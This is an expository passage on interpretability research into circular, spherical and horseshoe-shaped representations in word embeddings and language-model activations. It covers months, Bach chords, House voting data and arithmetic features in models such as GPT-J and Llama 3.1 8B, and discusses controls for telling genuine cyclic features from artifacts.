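Word embeddings do no arithmetic, so a circle in them can't be there to help with calendar arithmetic. Finding the same circle in a language model is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the model adds months by rotating them. But a model may acquire the circle from word statistics and later learn to use it, and the interventions on weekdays and months show that some models do use theirs.

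### Erasing the link between months

To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues edited the table of statistics for English Wikipedia. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings. They summarise this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but deleting sentences would also have changed how often months appear with other words.

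The circle survived the edit, with the months in the right order. The plane was found without "May", which is also a common verb. The embeddings had 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. This compression matters because embeddings with fewer dimensions keep only the strongest patterns in the whole table, and the edit changed just 144 of its 625 million entries. With enough dimensions, embeddings can reproduce the edited entries faithfully.

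The months' positions could be recovered because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. When Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, still with no association between months, the circle appeared again. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order.

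They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how likely each seasonal word is to appear. This favours a single two-dimensional feature over twelve separate ones, since the same variable determines the positions of "December" and "ski". The circle still comes from statistics, but it represents something more general than a list of month names.

Language models can also improve on the raw statistics. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" was out of place throughout the layers when it appeared alone, but when the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded in later layers.

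### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory beyond shifts along a calendar. They show that whenever a group of operations leaves the association between words unchanged, that group determines which shapes the embeddings can contain, while the sizes of those shapes depend on the text. Circles, for example, come from shifting every month by the same amount.

Musical chords have a richer symmetry. In 371 chorales by Bach, the association between two major or minor chords stays roughly the same when both move up or down in pitch together, or when an inversion swaps major and minor. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for the twelve major chords and one for the twelve minor. The measured embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and the main circle was the circle of fifths.

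For stars and other objects in the sky, the relevant operations are rotations of a sphere, so the theory predicts groups of three, five and seven dimensions instead of pairs. Storan and colleagues found this pattern in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Statistics can therefore also produce features of more than two dimensions, and a search for circles alone would miss most of their structure.

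### The horseshoe

Statisticians have long known that ordered data often form an arch when plotted in two dimensions, even if the values don't cycle. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace the discovery to David Kendall's work on putting archaeological finds in order. Ecologists find such arches in data collected along gradients of altitude or distance from water, and psychologists call them the Guttman effect.

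Diaconis and colleagues studied 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two voted differently. When they plotted the members using multidimensional scaling, a method closely related to PCA that starts from distances, each party formed its own horseshoe.

To explain the shape, they placed members at equal intervals along a line from 0 to 1, and made the dissimilarity between positions $s$ and $t$ equal to $1-e^{-|s-t|}$. This keeps small distances almost unchanged but compresses large ones, on the assumption that only the small ones are reliable. If the original distances had gone in unchanged, the method would have returned the straight line. With the compressed ones, the two leading coordinates are approximately proportional to

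$$\sin\big(3.67\,(s-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39\,(s-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The first coordinate rises along almost the whole line. The second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again, which bends the line into an arch. The first also turns back slightly near each end, so the tips curl inwards and the arch looks more like an unfinished circle.

The mathematics for historical years is nearly the same as for the months. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two years also fades roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows. Cycles and ordered lines both give waves, but the years form an open curve instead of a circle because 1700 and 2020 aren't neighbours.

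PCA can also produce waves from data that don't oscillate. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss work by Maxwell Shinn showing that this happens with signals that are smooth, or that have the same shape but start at different times. Such signals are common in brain recordings. In language models, activations at neighbouring positions in a text could have the same property, so a circle for position or for a running count needs more careful checking than one for weekdays.

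PCA only rotates the data and drops dimensions, so it cannot bend a straight line. If a PCA plot shows a horseshoe, the activations do curve, but the curve does not imply a cycle or two underlying variables. Very different datasets can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three datasets: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

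### Telling a horseshoe from a circle

An ideal horseshoe differs from an ideal circle in several measurable ways. The figures for the horseshoe follow from Diaconis and colleagues' formulas:

| | Circle | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|
| First and last values | Neighbours | Far apart |
| Turns completed by the two leading waves | 1 and 1 | 0.58 and 1.02 |
| Spread along the second component, relative to the first | 1 | 0.35 |
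| R-squared of the best single direction, for many values | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The last row matters most for explaining a failed probe. A horseshoe is two-dimensional, but a single-direction probe can still recover position along it quite accurately. The probe may miss exact values when there are many, but it can still distinguish the first from the last. A low R-squared in a plane that seems to contain an arc is therefore a reason to look for a true cycle or another cause, such as noise.

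Weekdays and months pass these checks fairly well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between neighbouring days range from 44° to 60°, so the ring has no large gap. In Storan and colleagues' month embeddings, the four largest eigenvalues came in two roughly equal pairs, as they must for a cycle.

Shuffling the labels is a weaker control here. The month embeddings matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. This shows that the months are in a real order, but points on a horseshoe would be too. A better control compares the circle with a smooth curve that doesn't repeat. Kumar and colleagues use a cubic polynomial, and accept a named shape only if the data support it at least 150 times as strongly as the cubic. A cubic can closely follow a single arch, but not a wave that repeats every ten numbers.

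They also check for circles by requiring the spread along the second direction to be at least 0.3 of the spread along the first. A straight line fails this check, but the ideal horseshoe in the table would barely pass, so the comparison with a cubic is the more useful safeguard.

### A shape borrowed from another concept

Even a true circle may belong to a different concept from the one the probe was trained on. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. If a model represents 21, a probe can therefore read the 1 from that representation, whether or not the model has a separate feature for the answer's last digit.

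Kumar and colleagues tested for this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using two-digit addition and multiplication. They took activations at the equals sign from five layers for 108 concepts, such as digits, carries and partial products. They repeated the analysis after removing the answer token's output direction, and again after rescaling every activation to the same length. Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and treatment counts as one case.

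They separate four claims that a successful probe tends to blur together:

| Claim | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The centroids differ more than with shuffled labels | 89% of 1,620 untreated cases |
| Shaped | A named shape clearly beats the cubic and passes stability checks | 419 of 1,330 |
| Owned | The shape's lead over the cubic grows after removing related concepts | 253 of 1,330 |
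| Used | Removing the shape's directions changes the answer's score more than removing random ones | About 42% of 1,330 |

The 1,330 cases are those with a list of related concepts and a shape that met at least a looser standard. Only 46 of them satisfied all four claims.

Surprisingly, a plain circle was the best description in only four of the 1,457 cases with a fitted shape. In most cases the best fit was either a ribbon (a helix that widens or narrows as the value increases) or a torus (here, two circles with different periods combined). This fits the earlier evidence that numbers are represented with several harmonics. A ring in a two-dimensional plot would have shown only part of either shape.

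### Why so few shapes are owned

To test ownership, Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts before running any experiments. For the last digit of a product, the list includes both factors, their last digits, the product of those digits and the carry. They removed every direction that carried any of these concepts and fitted the shape again. If the shape's lead over the cubic grew, they called it owned. Otherwise they called it inherited, as they did in 81% of cases.

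Under this strict rule, a shape counts as inherited even if its lead over the cubic only falls from 3,000 units of log evidence to 2,900, which still makes it overwhelmingly better. A shape that the removal leaves unchanged also counts as inherited. The label therefore doesn't mean that the shape disappeared when its relatives were removed.

Some concepts have almost no chance of passing. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the product of the last digits, so the average activation for each answer digit is a weighted average of the activations for those products. It must therefore lie in their subspace, and removing that subspace also removes the digit's shape. None of the 217 verdicts for answer digits and carries was "owned".

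The result also depends on which concepts the lists include. If a list omits the concept that produced the shape, the test can wrongly call the shape owned. If a list includes concepts that share directions with the one being tested, the test can remove that concept's own geometry and wrongly call the shape inherited. For example, a number's list includes its digits and each digit's list includes the number, so the test can call the shape inherited in both cases and find no concept that owns it.

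Some shapes do pass, including the one for the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. After Kumar and colleagues removed both digits, the ribbon's lead over the cubic nearly doubled. In a separate test, removing the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. GPT-J therefore seems to use a representation of this sum that the two digits don't explain.

The total of 46 is less striking than it seems, because about 33 cases would meet the requirements for shape, ownership and use by chance if the three were unrelated, given how often each is met on its own. The cases also overlap heavily. The same concept appears at several layers and under three treatments, and the 46 cases come from only 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept.

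Ownership and use were almost unrelated. Removing the shape's directions clearly affected the answer in 41% of owned cases and 42% of inherited ones. An intervention can therefore show that a model relies on a plane without showing which concept the plane represents.

A circle inherited from another feature is still multidimensional. If an answer's last digit lies on a circle that belongs to a partial product, a single-direction probe for the digit will still capture only one dimension of that circle. But the circle doesn't show that the model has a separate circular feature for the digit, or that changing the circle would change only the digit. The circle of months may be a similar case. The seasonal words suggest that it belongs to the time of year, so moving an activation from January to July might also make a model predict words about beaches instead of skis.
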